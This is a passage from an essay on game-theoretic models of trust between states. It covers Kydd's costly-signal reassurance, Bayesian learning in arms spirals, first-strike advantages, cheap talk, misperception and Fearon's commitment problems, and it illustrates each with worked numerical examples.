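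An invented island state could scrap either its landing ships or its coastal guns. Without the ships, any government would lose 0.2 in protection, because they would be of some use in a defensive war. A greedy government would lose another 0.6 because it hopes to invade its neighbour, making its total loss four times that of a security seeker. Scrapping the guns would lose either type 0.5, so it wouldn't reveal the government's motives, though it may look braver because it leaves the coast open.

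The ideal gesture would impose no loss on an honest state. Yoder distinguishes tying one's hands, which penalizes some later act, from sinking costs, which means accepting a loss now whatever happens later. A state that deposited its gold abroad, to be forfeited if it attacked, would be tying its hands. If it never meant to attack, it would lose only the use of the gold. Yoder finds few pure examples of hand-tying in the literature on reassurance. The gestures that scholars usually recommend also involve sunk costs for peaceful states.

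Leaving a weak neighbour alone is fairly close to the ideal gesture when the neighbour's land has little defensive value. The more useful the land is for defence, the less a state's restraint shows whether it is greedy or only seeking security.

Arms control treaties are harder to interpret, because a greedy state will gladly sign one that leaves it relatively stronger. Yoder concludes that signing a treaty is convincing only when its terms favour the other side, and such terms reduce the signer's ability to defend itself as well as to attack.

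Buying defensive weapons can convince other states that the buyer isn't greedy, but only under particular conditions. Other states must be able to tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, and with the leading weapons of a period they often can't. If defensive weapons are also more efficient, peaceful states can buy them without giving anything up, but moderately greedy states will buy them too, and only the greediest will stand out by choosing offensive ones. If offensive weapons are more efficient, choosing defensive ones is stronger evidence that a state is peaceful, but the peaceful state gets less protection for its money.

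A state can also give evidence that it is not greedy by helping to build and pay for international institutions that other states value. Membership alone is weaker evidence, since a state may join an institution in order to change it. Strict entry conditions can make membership more informative, because states committed to cooperation will be more willing to meet them. Kydd examined this idea in *Trust Building, Trust Breaking* (2001), a study of NATO's enlargement to include Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic.

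A state that does not contribute may still be peaceful. Yoder points out that a weaker state may let a stronger one support an arrangement that both like. In the late nineteenth century, the United States kept high tariffs while Britain maintained an open trading system. British observers could not easily tell whether the Americans disliked that system or liked it and were letting Britain maintain it.

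Each of these gestures could cost greedy states more than peaceful ones, though Montgomery doubts that a peaceful state can safely afford them.

### What the model takes for granted

Kydd's model assumes that both sides know what each type would gain and lose. In the worked example at even odds, a gesture that lowered its maker's payoff by 1.6 deterred a greedy actor that valued exploitation at 5. An actor that valued exploitation at 6 would gain 2 on average from being trusted, so it would make the gesture despite losing 1.6. The security seeker would take the gesture as proof, cooperate, and get 0. A gesture can therefore mislead a careful observer who slightly underestimates the other side's greed.

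The model also assumes that each side chooses its best action and draws the right inference from what it sees. In the textbook *International Relations Theory*, Kydd calls the assumption of rationality "clearly false, as a descriptive matter", though perhaps close enough in some settings and useful for building coherent theories. This is no objection here, because the question is what fully rational actors would do.

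Poor visibility is a problem even for fully rational actors. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2023) treats imperfect observation of an adversary's actions as a source of conflict distinct from doubt about its preferences. Suppose observers notice a real gesture 90 per cent of the time, but also think they see one 10 per cent of the time when none was made. An observer who starts with 50 per cent trust and sees a gesture should move to 90 per cent. One who starts at 10 per cent should move only to 50, still below the threshold of 2/3. More gestures could raise trust further if the errors were independent. But a single gesture can bring about cooperation from any starting level of trust only if observers hardly ever make mistakes.

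The maker's type must also stay fixed between the gesture and the main choice. If a government proves beyond doubt that it is a security seeker, but has a 40 per cent chance of losing power to a greedy successor before the main choice, its neighbour should be only 60 per cent confident of facing a security seeker then, and should refuse to cooperate. Destroying a weapon that takes ten years to replace reduces this problem, because the successor would also lack the weapon.

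Finally, both sides have to agree on what the gesture means. Kydd's two-round game always has another possible outcome, in which everybody defects in both rounds. If each security seeker expects the others to defect regardless, cooperating first would only invite exploitation, so nobody does it and nobody learns the others' motives. No player can escape this outcome alone, even if all of them are security seekers. Kydd sets it aside as unrealistic, arguing that players with enough trust would not settle on defection when they could do better together. That seems reasonable for two governments that can talk. Talking may not prove their motives, but it can establish what a particular withdrawal is meant to show.

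Agreement is harder to reach with a wider audience. Gyarmathy and Lukyanov model two groups whose members meet generation after generation, with a small chance that a private message of reassurance becomes public. News of a message that succeeded may lead everyone to expect peace, which then lasts, while news of one that failed may lead to permanent distrust. Both outcomes can be stable under the same payoffs, so whether a group of security seekers remains at peace or in conflict may depend on how people interpreted one early attempt at reconciliation.

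## How often does rational learning lead two security seekers astray?

A security seeker that arms instead of making a gesture also gives its neighbour misleading evidence about its motives. In *Game Theory and the Spiral Model* (1997), Kydd showed that a rational government should grow more afraid when it sees another state build weapons, even if neither side is biased. Acharya and Ramsay, in *The Calculus of the Security Dilemma* (2013), believe this was the first formal treatment of a security dilemma between states unsure of each other's motives.

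The result seems to weaken Kydd's own thesis, because if two security seekers can frighten each other by reasoning correctly, a spiral can occur without greed or bias. Kydd accepts that such spirals happen but expects them to be a small minority. Whether he is right depends on how often peaceful states arm and what their neighbours conclude from it.

### Why a rational neighbour takes fright

Jervis argued that governments often cannot read motives from weapons and so tend to assume the worst. Glaser objected in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) that if weapons reveal nothing about motives, seeing them should not change a rational government's beliefs.

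An arms race can leave both sides less safe than before by changing what each believes about the other's greed. Counting weapons does not explain this loss of safety. If one state adds ten ships and its neighbour adds ten in reply, the first state is weaker than it was just after launching its ships, but it may have lost only money compared with before the race.

If a peaceful state sees its neighbour arming and is sure that the neighbour fears it, the buildup is no evidence of greed, since a frightened security seeker would arm too. But the state knows that its own intentions are peaceful, and the neighbour may know this as well, perhaps from its spies. A neighbour that felt safe would have less need to arm for defence, so greed becomes a more likely explanation. Jervis had explored the extreme case, in which a biased government assumes that the other side feels secure. Glaser, drawing on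 Kydd, points out that believing the other side might feel secure is enough to start a spiral. He adds that this can happen even if no state is greedy, in answer to the political theorist Alexander Wendt, who had used predatory states to explain how anarchy becomes competitive.

### What a buildup does to trust

Suppose a government sees a 60 per cent chance that its neighbour is a security seeker. Suppose also that greedy states always build, and that security seekers build half the time, some out of fear and others for different defensive reasons. Glaser notes that even a pure security seeker may want offensive weapons, for example to protect an ally or to retake ground lost at the start of a war.

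Out of 100 such neighbours, 60 are security seekers, and 30 of those build. All 40 greedy states build too. So 30 of the 70 builders are security seekers, and trust in a neighbour that builds should fall to about 43 per cent. The 30 neighbours that hold back are all security seekers, so trust in them should rise to 100 per cent.

If the neighbour really is a security seeker, trust ends at 43 per cent half the time and at 100 per cent the other half, an average of about 71 per cent. Learning therefore moves belief towards the truth on average, but half of the governments that face a security seeker end up further from the truth than they began.

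The table shows what changes if security seekers build more or less often. Initial trust is 60 per cent throughout, and greedy states always build.

| How often security seekers build | Trust after a buildup | Average trust in a true security seeker |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 57% | 62% |
| 50% | 43% | 71% |
| 10% | 13% | 91% |

When security seekers rarely arm, false alarms are rare, but each does far more damage because a security seeker that does arm looks very much like a greedy state.

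### Why learning helps on average

The rise in average trust does not depend on these numbers. Francetich and Kreps (2014) show in *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average* that new evidence does not, on average, lower the probability a Bayesian gives to the truth.

A short proof shows that average trust in a true security seeker cannot fall below its initial level. Let p be the initial trust, f(x) the probability that a security seeker produces evidence x, and m(x) the probability of seeing x from a neighbour of unknown type. By Bayes' rule, trust after seeing x is p × f(x)/m(x). A true security seeker produces x with probability f(x), so average trust in it is p times the sum of f(x)²/m(x) over all possible evidence. That sum equals 1 plus the sum of (f(x) − m(x))²/m(x), which cannot be negative, so average trust is at least p. In the example, f is 0.5 for both building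 and restraint, while m is 0.7 for building and 0.3 for restraint. The sum is about 1.19, so average trust rises from 0.6 to about 0.71.

Before it sees anything, the government doing the learning should expect its trust to stay, on average, at the 60 per cent it began with. It has a 70 per cent chance of ending at 43 per cent trust and a 30 per cent chance of ending at 100. Its neighbour knows that it is itself a security seeker, so it should expect the government's trust in it to rise to 71 per cent on average. Hart and Rinott (2022), in *Posterior Probabilities*, prove a general version of this result: an outsider who knows the truth always rates the learner's chance of becoming confident of it higher than the learner does.

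Each additional observation raises the average again, as Hart and Rinott explain in a companion paper. If the security seeker in the example decided afresh each year whether to build, it would have a 1 in 32 chance of building five years running. A government that saw five buildups in a row would have about 4 per cent trust in a harmless neighbour. Real learning is probably slower, because a state that is frightened one year is likely to be frightened the next.

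Cooperation can also fall when average trust rises. Suppose two security seekers each begin with 60 per cent trust and need only 50 per cent to cooperate. Without any evidence, they would cooperate. If they first watch each other and each builds half the time, they will cooperate only when both hold back, which happens in one pair out of four. Their average trust rises from 60 to 71 per cent, but their chance of cooperating falls from 100 to 25 per cent. The same evidence protects them when the neighbour is greedy, so neither is foolish to use it.

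Trust moves in the right direction on average even if the initial level is inaccurate, but the initial level must be accurate for the resulting beliefs to match how often states really are peaceful. If only 30 per cent of neighbours are security seekers and a government starts out assuming 60 per cent, it will put the chance that a builder is a security seeker at 43 per cent, when the true figure is about 18 per cent. A government that starts out certain that its neighbour is greedy will never learn otherwise, because Bayes' rule cannot raise a probability of zero.

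### Why two security seekers are seldom the ones racing

Now suppose that many pairs of states form at random, that 60 per cent of states are security seekers, and that these build half the time whoever their partner is, while greedy states always build. Both states build in 49 per cent of pairs, and in 9 per cent both build and both are security seekers. So about 18 per cent of the pairs in which both build consist of two security seekers, and the rest contain at least one greedy state. Tragic races are the minority because they require two security seekers to build at once, and each builds only half the time.

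Tragic spirals are rarer still in Kydd's model, because each state receives a private intelligence report on the other's motives before it chooses. The report is right more often than wrong, and neither state knows what the other's report says. A security seeker is trusting if its report is favourable and fearful if not. The states can then build weapons or attack, and after seeing what happened they have one more chance to attack. Kydd includes a first-strike advantage because without one there would be no danger of war between security seekers.

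In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing its strategy alone. In the model's spiral equilibrium, trusting security seekers hold back, while fearful ones build, as greedy states do. Suppose the reports are right 80 per cent of the time and initial trust is again 60 per cent. A favourable report raises trust to about 86 per cent, and an unfavourable one lowers it to about 27. Two security seekers both build only if both reports are wrong, which happens 4 per cent of the time. Each one's trust in the other then falls from 27 to about 7 per cent. Each reasons that a peaceful neighbour would have built only if it had received a wrong report, a one-in-five chance, while a greedy neighbour would certainly have built.

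That is a tragic spiral without any error of reasoning, but it is rare. A security seeker facing a greedy state usually gets a correct warning and arms, so races with a greedy participant remain common. Two security seekers now make up about 3 per cent of all pairs in which both sides build, instead of 18. More accurate reports would reduce that share further. In his 2005 book, Kydd draws the general conclusion that tragic spirals are "likely to be a small proportion of observed conflicts", especially as information improves. Acemoglu and Wolitzky quote this conclusion but find that it can fail when states keep misreading each other's actions over a long relationship.

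The conclusion also depends on how much trust the states need. In the earlier worked example, a state needs to be two-thirds sure that its neighbour will hold back. A trusting state is 86 per cent sure that its neighbour is peaceful, but there is a one-in-five chance that a peaceful neighbour is frightened and building. The chance that the neighbour will hold back is therefore 69 per cent, which is barely enough. If both states were as exposed as Metternich's Austria and needed 95 per cent, every security seeker would build, even after a favourable report. Pairs of security seekers would then make up 36 per cent of the races. If 90 per cent of states were security seekers, such pairs would make up 81 per cent.

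In those races, the states would waste money on arms, but they would avoid the growing suspicion that makes a spiral dangerous. Both types of state would build up, so a buildup would not show which type a state is.

In *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Baliga and Sjöström (2004) model an arms race in which nearly all players have the preferences of a stag hunt, but each thinks there is a small chance that the other would arm regardless. They show that even a tiny chance of this can make an arms race certain, through what they call a multiplier effect.

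An invented population of 100 states shows how that can happen. One state always arms. A second arms if it sees at least a 1 per cent chance that its partner will, a third if it sees at least a 2 per cent chance, and so on. The first state's presence leads the second to arm, those two lead the third to arm, and eventually all 100 arm. Almost every race is then between states that would rather not have raced, which is the opposite of Kydd's prediction.

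This result requires a population that includes some very nervous states and has no large gaps between levels of nervousness. It also assumes that states choose once, without first learning about each other. When Baliga and Sjöström let the players exchange messages that don't themselves affect payoffs, and the chance of meeting a committed armer is small enough, there is an equilibrium in which an arms race almost never occurs. The model without messages is therefore a better guide to states that don't know each other and must decide quickly than to neighbours that have years to talk and watch each other.

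### Who can afford to hold back?

Kydd's model also has an equilibrium in which fearful security seekers hold back to show that they are not greedy. Weak states, and states for which arms races and war are especially expensive, are the most likely to do this. Weakness can have a different effect from exposure, which makes states need more trust before they cooperate. If a small state would lose a war with or without another regiment, it gives up little protection by not raising one, and it gains a great deal if its restraint ends the race. A state whose survival depends on the extra regiment risks much more by holding back.

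Restraint is informative only if a greedy state in the same position would have built up its arms. A weak greedy state may hold back too, as may a rising one that is biding its time. Reassuring words are no substitute for restraint. In a 1907 interview, Kaiser Wilhelm II claimed that the German navy was being built against the Japanese. Kydd remarks that this only made relations with Britain worse.

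Restraint may even reduce the danger from a greedy state. Glaser treats greed and insecurity as separate, so a state can want its neighbour's land and also fear its neighbour. Making such a state feel safer removes one of its reasons to attack, and this may outweigh the military strength lost through restraint. Restraint has no such benefit if the greedy state already feels secure.

### When the errors stop cancelling out

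Learning helps on average only if governments know how each type of state tends to behave. According to Acemoglu and Wolitzky, Jervis attributed misperceptions to psychological factors and other systematic mistakes. Psychologists have found, for instance, that people tend to explain their own acts by circumstances and other people's by character. A government with that habit will see its own weapons as a response to danger and its neighbour's as a sign of ambition.

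Suppose security seekers build half the time, but a government believes they build only 5 per cent of the time because it assumes peaceful neighbours know they have nothing to fear from it. If it starts at 60 per cent trust and sees a buildup, its trust falls to about 7 per cent, instead of the 43 per cent it would reach using the correct rate. Its trust in a true security seeker falls on average to about 53 per cent, so the evidence now moves it away from the truth even though it applies Bayes' rule correctly to its mistaken beliefs.

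Further evidence can make matters worse. Suppose that greedy states build in 80 per cent of years and security seekers in 50 per cent, with each year's choice independent. Two governments watch the same security seeker build in five years out of ten, and each starts out 60 per cent confident that it is a security seeker. The first government knows the true rates and ends up about 93 per cent confident. The second wrongly believes that security seekers build in only 10 per cent of years, so it takes building half the time as a sign of greed, and its confidence falls to about 8 per cent.

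Glaser describes how a democracy could make this mistake. It believes that its open politics make its peaceful aims obvious, so it sees no need to limit its buildup. Its adversary is less sure of those aims and arms in reply. The democracy thinks the adversary knew it had no need to arm, and so concludes that the adversary must be greedy. Kydd argues that openness can reassure other states, but a democracy that overestimates this effect may be more prone to a spiral than one that knows its aims are unclear to others.

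Wheeler, in *Psychological Drivers of Distrust Between Adversaries*, attributes the beliefs that promote distrust to the psychology of decision-makers and the stories their societies tell, whereas Mearsheimer blames the structure of international politics. If Wheeler is right, better reasoning could prevent some of these spirals. But even an unbiased government may underestimate how often fear makes peaceful states arm, because it has seen only a few do so or has met them only in calm times. Such a government is fully rational in the sense used here, yet it could remain wrong about a peaceful neighbour for years, until it had seen enough other states to correct its estimate.

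## Can security seekers fight even when each knows what the other wants?

Suppose two governments each know that the other wants only to keep what it has. According to Kydd, neither then has a reason to attack. Other theorists have found several ways rational states could still arm or fight. Some can occur without any uncertainty about motives, and others require only a little.

### When striking first pays

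In the earlier payoff table, a security seeker gets 4 from mutual cooperation and 3 from exploiting a partner that cooperates. A first-strike advantage, the gain from attacking first instead of being attacked, raises the payoff from exploitation. If that payoff is e and the others stay the same, the trust threshold is 2/(6 − e).

| Payoff from exploiting | Trust needed to cooperate |
|---|---|
| 3 | 67% |
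| 3.5 | 80% |
| 3.9 | 95% |
| Above 4 | No level is enough |

At 3.9, a state will cooperate only if it is almost certain that its partner will too. Above 4, it does better by striking even if it is certain that its partner will cooperate, so two security seekers fight even when each knows the other is one. Schweller allowed for this exception.

Fearon illustrates the extreme case with two gunslingers. Each would most like to shoot the other in the back, but would rather leave the other alone than risk a gunfight. Both would accept a truce, but without a sheriff to enforce it, neither can be relied on to keep it. Players who meet repeatedly can often escape a prisoner's dilemma, because each can punish a partner who cheats. Repetition does not help the gunslingers, because the one who is cheated is dead and cannot punish the other.

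The same article gives a condition under which states cannot keep the peace. Suppose two equal states dispute something worth 1 to each of them, and whichever attacks first has a 70 per cent chance of winning it all, 40 percentage points more than the defender. If each side loses 0.25 by fighting, win or lose, each expects 0.45 from attacking, and any division that gives both at least 0.45 can last. If each loses only 0.15, each expects 0.55 from attacking, and no division can give both that much. In general, peace cannot last when attacking instead of defending raises a state's chance of winning by more than the two sides' combined losses from fighting.

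Fearon's states each want something that the other might get. Two security seekers who agree on what belongs to whom have no such prize, so exploiting the other could be worth more to them than peace only if it made them safer. Destroying a neighbour's forces can do this by removing a danger that peace would leave in place.

Even a small chance of being attacked can make it rational to strike first if the first-strike advantage is large. If a state that strikes first survives with probability 0.7 and its victim with probability 0.3, then a state that waits survives with probability 1 − 0.7h, where h is the chance that its neighbour will one day strike without warning. A state that cares only about survival should therefore strike now only if h is above 43 per cent. But if the attacker survives with probability 0.99 and the victim with probability 0.01, it should strike if h is just over 1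 per cent. The neighbour can do the same calculation, which gives the first state a further reason to expect an attack.

If h is zero, this reasoning never starts, because each state would attack only if it expected the other to. That situation is a stag hunt, and Fearon thinks two states could easily solve it by talking if coordination were their only difficulty. He also cites work in which Robert Powell finds that rational adversaries don't develop the "reciprocal fear of surprise attack" that the economist Thomas Schelling had suggested might drive them to war. So a first-strike advantage can turn slight doubt into war, but if there is no doubt, the states must also have something to fight over.

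An offensive advantage does not always make peace impossible to keep. Fearon shows that it may if attacking improves a state's chance of winning. If attacking only reduces the attacker's losses from fighting, fewer bargains are acceptable to both sides, but some remain. And if new weapons make both total victory and total defeat more likely, states that care mostly about survival may become less willing to fight.

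Fearon also doubts that the extreme case explains many wars. European leaders in July 1914 apparently held extreme views about the benefits of striking first, but they had lived at peace with the same military technology until then. First-strike worries arose late in the crisis, and leaders weighed them against the political disadvantages of attacking first. Fearon thinks first-strike advantages more often worsen other causes of war by leaving fewer bargains that both sides would keep.

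### Known motives, unknown weapons

Two security seekers may know each other's motives and still be unsure how much an attacker would gain. Acharya and Ramsay model two states that do not know whether offence or defence has the advantage. If defence has it, the states are in a stag hunt, and exploiting is worth 3 in the payoff table; if offence has it, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, and exploiting is worth more than 4.

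Each state has a private, almost exact estimate of the balance between offence and defence. Both states still defect, however strongly their estimates favour defence.

To see why, put the balance on a scale where numbers above zero favour defence. One state measures it exactly, and the other is never wrong by more than 1 point. With the payoffs in the table, a state cooperates only if it sees at least a two-thirds chance that the other will. The reasoning then goes as follows:

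1. A state with an estimate of −1 or lower knows that offence has the advantage, so it defects.
2. A state with an estimate just above −1 thinks the other's estimate is as likely to be lower as higher. If it is lower, the other will defect. The chance of cooperation is therefore at most about one half, which is too low, so this state defects as well.
3. The range of estimates at which states defect is now wider. A state just above the new limit faces the same problem, and it defects too.

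With these payoffs, each further round of reasoning raises the limit by a third of a point, so the limit rises without bound. A state with an estimate of 100 is certain that the game is a stag hunt, certain that the other state is certain of this, and so on through almost a hundred layers of belief. The limit still reaches 100 after about 300 rounds.

No government reasons like this, and Acharya and Ramsay treat the reasoning as a metaphor for leaders' deep fears about how others see them. But the literal version matters for fully rational actors. If both states stopped after ten rounds of reasoning, and each knew that the other would, states with estimates above about 2.7 could cooperate, so better reasoning makes the outcome worse here.

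The result holds only if cooperation is the riskier choice, meaning that a state will cooperate only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. Strong defences can lower that threshold. If they left an exploited security seeker with a payoff of 1.5 instead of 0, it would need only a one-third chance that the other would cooperate, and cooperation could survive. The estimates must also be private. If both states saw one favourable measurement and each knew that the other had seen it, they would face an ordinary stag hunt again.

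Defecting in this model can mean arming or attacking. Acharya and Ramsay think their assumptions fit the period before the First World War, when the relevant doubt was about military technology, but not the period before the Second, when Germany wanted to revise the status quo. They do not try to show how often states are in a situation like the one before the First World War.

### Why talk helps in one model and fails in another

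Acharya and Ramsay find that it often doesn't help for the two states to tell each other their estimates, because a state that plans to defect still wants the other to cooperate, which gives it 3 instead of 2 in the payoff table. Suppose some states would cooperate after hearing a reassuring message, and consider the one with the lowest estimate. A partner with a slightly lower estimate will defect but would send the same message, so the message gives the first state too little protection.

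They prove that talk fails when only one state can speak, no matter how many messages it can choose from. When both can speak and each has two possible messages, their proof holds only if the trust threshold is above 7/8. The proof would therefore cover two very exposed states, but not two states with the payoffs in the table. They leave open whether a richer exchange could work, and suspect costly signals often would.

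In *The Hobbesian Trap*, Baliga and Sjöström (2011) explain how talk can succeed. The states in their model are certain about military technology, but each state's cost of being aggressive is known only to itself. Suppose this cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, a state gains 0.01 before that cost by exploiting a peaceful partner, and it loses 1.2 if exploited. Only the 1 per cent of states with costs below 0.01 are greedy. Without talk, the multiplier effect from Baliga and Sjöström's earlier model leads every state to choose aggression.

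Now let both states first say "Hawk" or "Dove", at no cost. In the equilibrium that Baliga and Sjöström construct, the states sort themselves by cost:

- The 15 per cent with the lowest costs say "Dove" and then act aggressively. Most of them are not greedy, but they lose so little by aggression that they won't risk being exploited.
- The next 5 per cent say "Hawk".
- The remaining 80 per cent say "Dove" and cooperate if the other state says it too.

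A state that would like peace says "Hawk" because it badly wants to know what its partner will do. If both say "Hawk", each can infer that the other is not greedy, and they cooperate. If only one does, both expect aggression and choose it. A greedy state will be aggressive in any case, so it has no use for this information. It says "Dove" because that gives it the best chance of finding a partner to exploit.

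With these numbers, talk raises the share of pairs that end in peace from zero to about 63 per cent. In another 24 per cent, one state cooperates and the other exploits it. If only one state in 10,000 is greedy, about 95 per cent of pairs end in peace. But when 1 per cent are greedy, many peaceful states still suffer because they trust the word "Dove".

The two models differ in what the states are unsure about. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, a state's cost of aggression is unrelated to its partner's, and states with different costs want different things from talking, so their messages can reveal their costs. In Acharya and Ramsay's model, both states are estimating the same fact. A state that is barely willing to cooperate is almost identical to one that is barely unwilling, and both want to send the most reassuring message, so their messages don't distinguish them. Real rivals probably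 have both kinds of doubt. Talk should then be more useful for learning how much a government dislikes war than for learning whether the latest missiles favour the attacker. A joint inspection or a public test might be a better way to settle the question about missiles.

Talk by outsiders can also make war more likely. In Thucydides' account of the Peloponnesian War, as Baliga and Sjöström retell it, neither Athens nor Sparta wanted to fight, but each became convinced that war was imminent and wanted to move first. Diplomats from Corcyra, which needed Athenian help against Corinth, told Athens that war with Sparta was coming anyway. Corinth's diplomats urged Sparta to act before Athens grew stronger. A fully rational listener would have discounted both warnings because the diplomats wanted an ally, but might not have dismissed them entirely.

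### Conflict by accident

A peaceful act can also start a conflict if the other side misreads it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky distinguish three problems that everyday language tends to run together:

- **Mistrust** is doubt about the other side's preferences or capabilities.
- **Misperception** is a mistaken or unclear view of what the other side did.
- **Misunderstanding** is doubt about what the other side has seen, or how much it now trusts you.

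They cite Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan as Speaker of the US House of Representatives as an event that two sides read differently. Most Americans thought it was consistent with the existing arrangement over the island, while China saw it as a significant escalation.

The model starts with some mistrust, so the states do not fully know each other's motives. The initial trust is high enough for cooperation, but rare accidents undermine it. The two states take turns moving first. The second state sees the first one's action but sometimes mistakes a peaceful act for a hostile one, never the reverse.

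Taking turns makes cooperation easier if misreadings are rare. With the payoffs in the table and a 5 per cent chance of misreading, the first mover needs only about 53 per cent trust, compared with 67 per cent when both move at once. The temptation to exploit a cooperating partner disappears because the partner sees an attack and responds.

Suppose both states are security seekers, each has 70 per cent trust in the other, and greedy states always act aggressively. State A makes a peaceful first move, and state B misreads it as hostile. B's trust in A falls to about 10 per cent, so B acts aggressively on its turn.

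What happens next depends on whether A knows about the mistake. If A knows, it understands why B was aggressive, and its trust in B stays at 70 per cent. A then makes another peaceful move, which B has a 95 per cent chance of reading correctly. If it does, B knows that A is a security seeker, because a greedy state would never have made that move. Acemoglu and Wolitzky prove that two security seekers eventually settle into peace when both sides can see every misreading.

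If A does not know about the mistake, it sees only B's aggression. A knows that B may have misread the first move, or that it may have misread B itself, but greed is still the more likely explanation. A's trust falls to about 19 per cent, and it becomes aggressive too. B expects aggression at this point whether A is greedy or a security seeker, so it learns nothing new. Neither makes another peaceful move, so a single error leaves two security seekers in permanent conflict.

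This trap depends on the strong assumption that each state cares only about its payoff in the current round. If A makes one more peaceful move, it loses about 1.3 points on average in that round, mainly because B is probably greedy. But the move has an 18 per cent chance of restoring peace, which would be worth 2 points in every later round, so A gains about 0.35 points on average in each of those rounds. A state that valued the next four rounds as much as the current one would therefore find the move worthwhile. Acemoglu and Wolitzky make a similar point about how forward-looking leaders could break a cycle of conflict. Their example is Nelson Mandela, who wore the Springbok rugby jersey at the 1995 World Cup, a gesture of reconciliation that was hard to misread.

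Forgetting can also end a conflict. In another version of the model, each generation knows only the latest act, not how the conflict began. A generation born into a new conflict takes it as strong evidence that the other side is greedy. After many years, a conflict is weaker evidence, because there have been many chances for an accident to start one. Eventually a generation tries peace again, and cooperation lasts until the next misreading.

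With the same numbers, this fresh start comes every 13 rounds, and the second mover acts aggressively in about 29 per cent of rounds. Cutting the misreading rate from 5 per cent to 1 per cent lowers that share only to about 25 per cent, because each misreading is then more convincing evidence of greed, so a fresh start comes only every 58 rounds. However rare misreadings become, the share never falls below about 23 per cent unless initial trust also improves.

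This is why Acemoglu and Wolitzky reject Kydd's prediction that tragic spirals will be rare. Their objection is sound for actors with short memories, and it may describe feuding communities better than governments that keep records. They compare the model to Colombia, where Liberals and Conservatives fought repeatedly from 1851 and hard-line leaders arranged a power-sharing agreement in 1957. But those parties also wanted to govern, so fear was not their only reason to fight. Fully rational security seekers who have long memories and care about the future should avoid conflict more often than the model suggests, especially if they can tell each other what they think they saw.

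The hostile action in this model could be an arms purchase, a border raid or a war. The repeated version best fits conflicts that both sides survive, because the players can learn or forget only if the game continues. If a misreading sets off a decisive first strike, there is no later round in which to correct it.

### Promises that a stronger state would break

Rational states can also fight because one of them will later be strong enough to break a bargain. Fearon (1995) calls this a commitment problem. In its purest form, each state knows what the other wants, those wants never change, and both would prefer a lasting settlement to war.

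Suppose two states dispute a possession that yields 1 each year. Both value each year's payoff 10 per cent less than the previous year's, so having all of it for ever is worth 10. One state is declining. It has a 60 per cent chance of winning a war this year, but only a 30 per cent chance from next year on. War would reduce its payoff by 2, so fighting is worth 4 to it this year and would be worth only 1 next year.

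From next year, the rising state will offer the declining state a peace worth only 1, the least it would accept. The most the rising state can add is the whole of this year's yield, also worth 1. After discounting, the two are worth 1.9 today, which is less than the declining state expects from attacking now, so it attacks. Both sides would prefer an equal division every year, worth 5 to each, to war. But the rising state cannot guarantee that it will still share equally once it can demand more.

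In Fearon's account, the declining state in this example fears the peace it would later have to accept, not an attack. Germany's leaders had a similar worry about Russia in 1914. Even if it never invaded Germany or Austria-Hungary, a stronger Russia could have pressed harder in the Balkans, and Austria would have had to give way. This fear made German leaders more willing to risk war, but Fearon does not think it caused the war alone, since they apparently hoped at first that Russia would back down.

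A rising state can sometimes prevent such a war by giving up part of its new strength. European powers once practiced "compensation", in which a state that gained territory let others make gains too. This works only if the sources of power can be transferred, and a growing population is much harder to transfer than a province.

Fearon's argument applies only if the two states have a dispute. If two security seekers agree on their border and everything else, the rising one will have nothing to demand once it is stronger, so the other has no reason to fear the later peace. The problem returns when one state cannot feel safe without something that belongs to the other. In 1939 Stalin wanted some tiny Finnish islands that he seems to have considered necessary for defending Leningrad. Finland refused, partly because it expected him to use them to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Stalin's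 treatment of the Baltic states makes him a poor example of a security seeker, but a more peaceful Soviet leader might also have wanted the islands, and could not easily have made a believable promise never to use the advantage they gave. Fearon adds that war over strategic land requires the land to come in large pieces, because if the two sides could trade it in small enough amounts, no single concession would greatly change the military balance.

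Commitment problems can also reduce the value of peace. In Fearon's 2018 model, each state's arming to deter leads its rival to arm further. To illustrate this feedback with invented numbers, suppose peace without arms is worth 100 to each of two states, and attacking an unarmed neighbour is worth 110. Each unit of the neighbour's arms reduces the value of attacking it by 2, and each unit a state holds lowers its own payoff by 1. Five units should then be enough to deter an attack.

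But if both states buy 5 units, peace is worth only 95 to each, and attacking becomes attractive again. Each then needs 7.5 units, which lowers the value of peace to 92.5, so each needs still more. This process stops at 10 units each, twice the amount that first seemed necessary. The states remain at peace with 90 each, and neither has misjudged the other.

Weaker defences make this much more expensive. If each unit reduced the value of attack by only 1.2, each state would need 50 units and would spend half the value of peace on arms. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents another model of arming and attack, in which states do best when defence has a large advantage. They do worse when offence has a large advantage, because war is likely, and worst when the balance is somewhere between the two.

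If attacking an unarmed neighbour is worth less than 100 to each of two pure security seekers, neither needs arms to deter the other. The waste in the example comes from the extra 10 that a successful attack would bring. A state that is safe and content gets no such gain, though it might if it expected the neighbour to become dangerous later.

Doubt about future motives can therefore recreate much of the danger that knowing present motives removes. Suppose a peaceful neighbour has a 2 per cent chance each year of becoming permanently greedy, which adds up to about 45 per cent over 30 years. In the earlier example, a first strike became worthwhile at 43 per cent, so this risk is slightly more than enough if a greedy neighbour would certainly attack without warning. But a state that would see the change coming and could arm in time has no reason to attack now, only to keep some forces ready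 and watch its neighbour's politics. Uncertainty about the future thus explains moderate arming better than it explains war, except where a neighbour could turn greedy and strike too quickly for anyone to respond.

### Do these routes refute Kydd?

Most of them fall outside Kydd's premises. Fearon's commitment problems arise mainly in bargaining over a known dispute, which Kydd treats separately. The danger that a state will become greedy later conflicts with Kydd's assumption that a state's type stays fixed. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's permanent conflicts begin with doubt about present motives, but Kydd thinks states can remove that kind of doubt, and patient states have good reason to try.

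Acharya and Ramsay's result is harder to reconcile with Kydd's thesis. In their model, states can know that both are security seekers, reason without error, have nothing in dispute, and still defect. This shows that mutual recognition is not always enough for peace. But the result depends on private estimates, endless chains of reasoning, and payoffs that make cooperation the riskier choice, and it leaves out the costly signals on which Kydd relies. It therefore gives little reason to expect that rational security seekers will usually fight.

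Together, these models further weaken Kydd's inference from failed reassurance to motives. Before inferring motives this way, a historian would also have to ask whether the two sides disagreed about a possession, whether power was shifting between them, how much either could gain by striking first, and whether each knew what the other had seen.

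## Can an actor reveal its motives without endangering itself?

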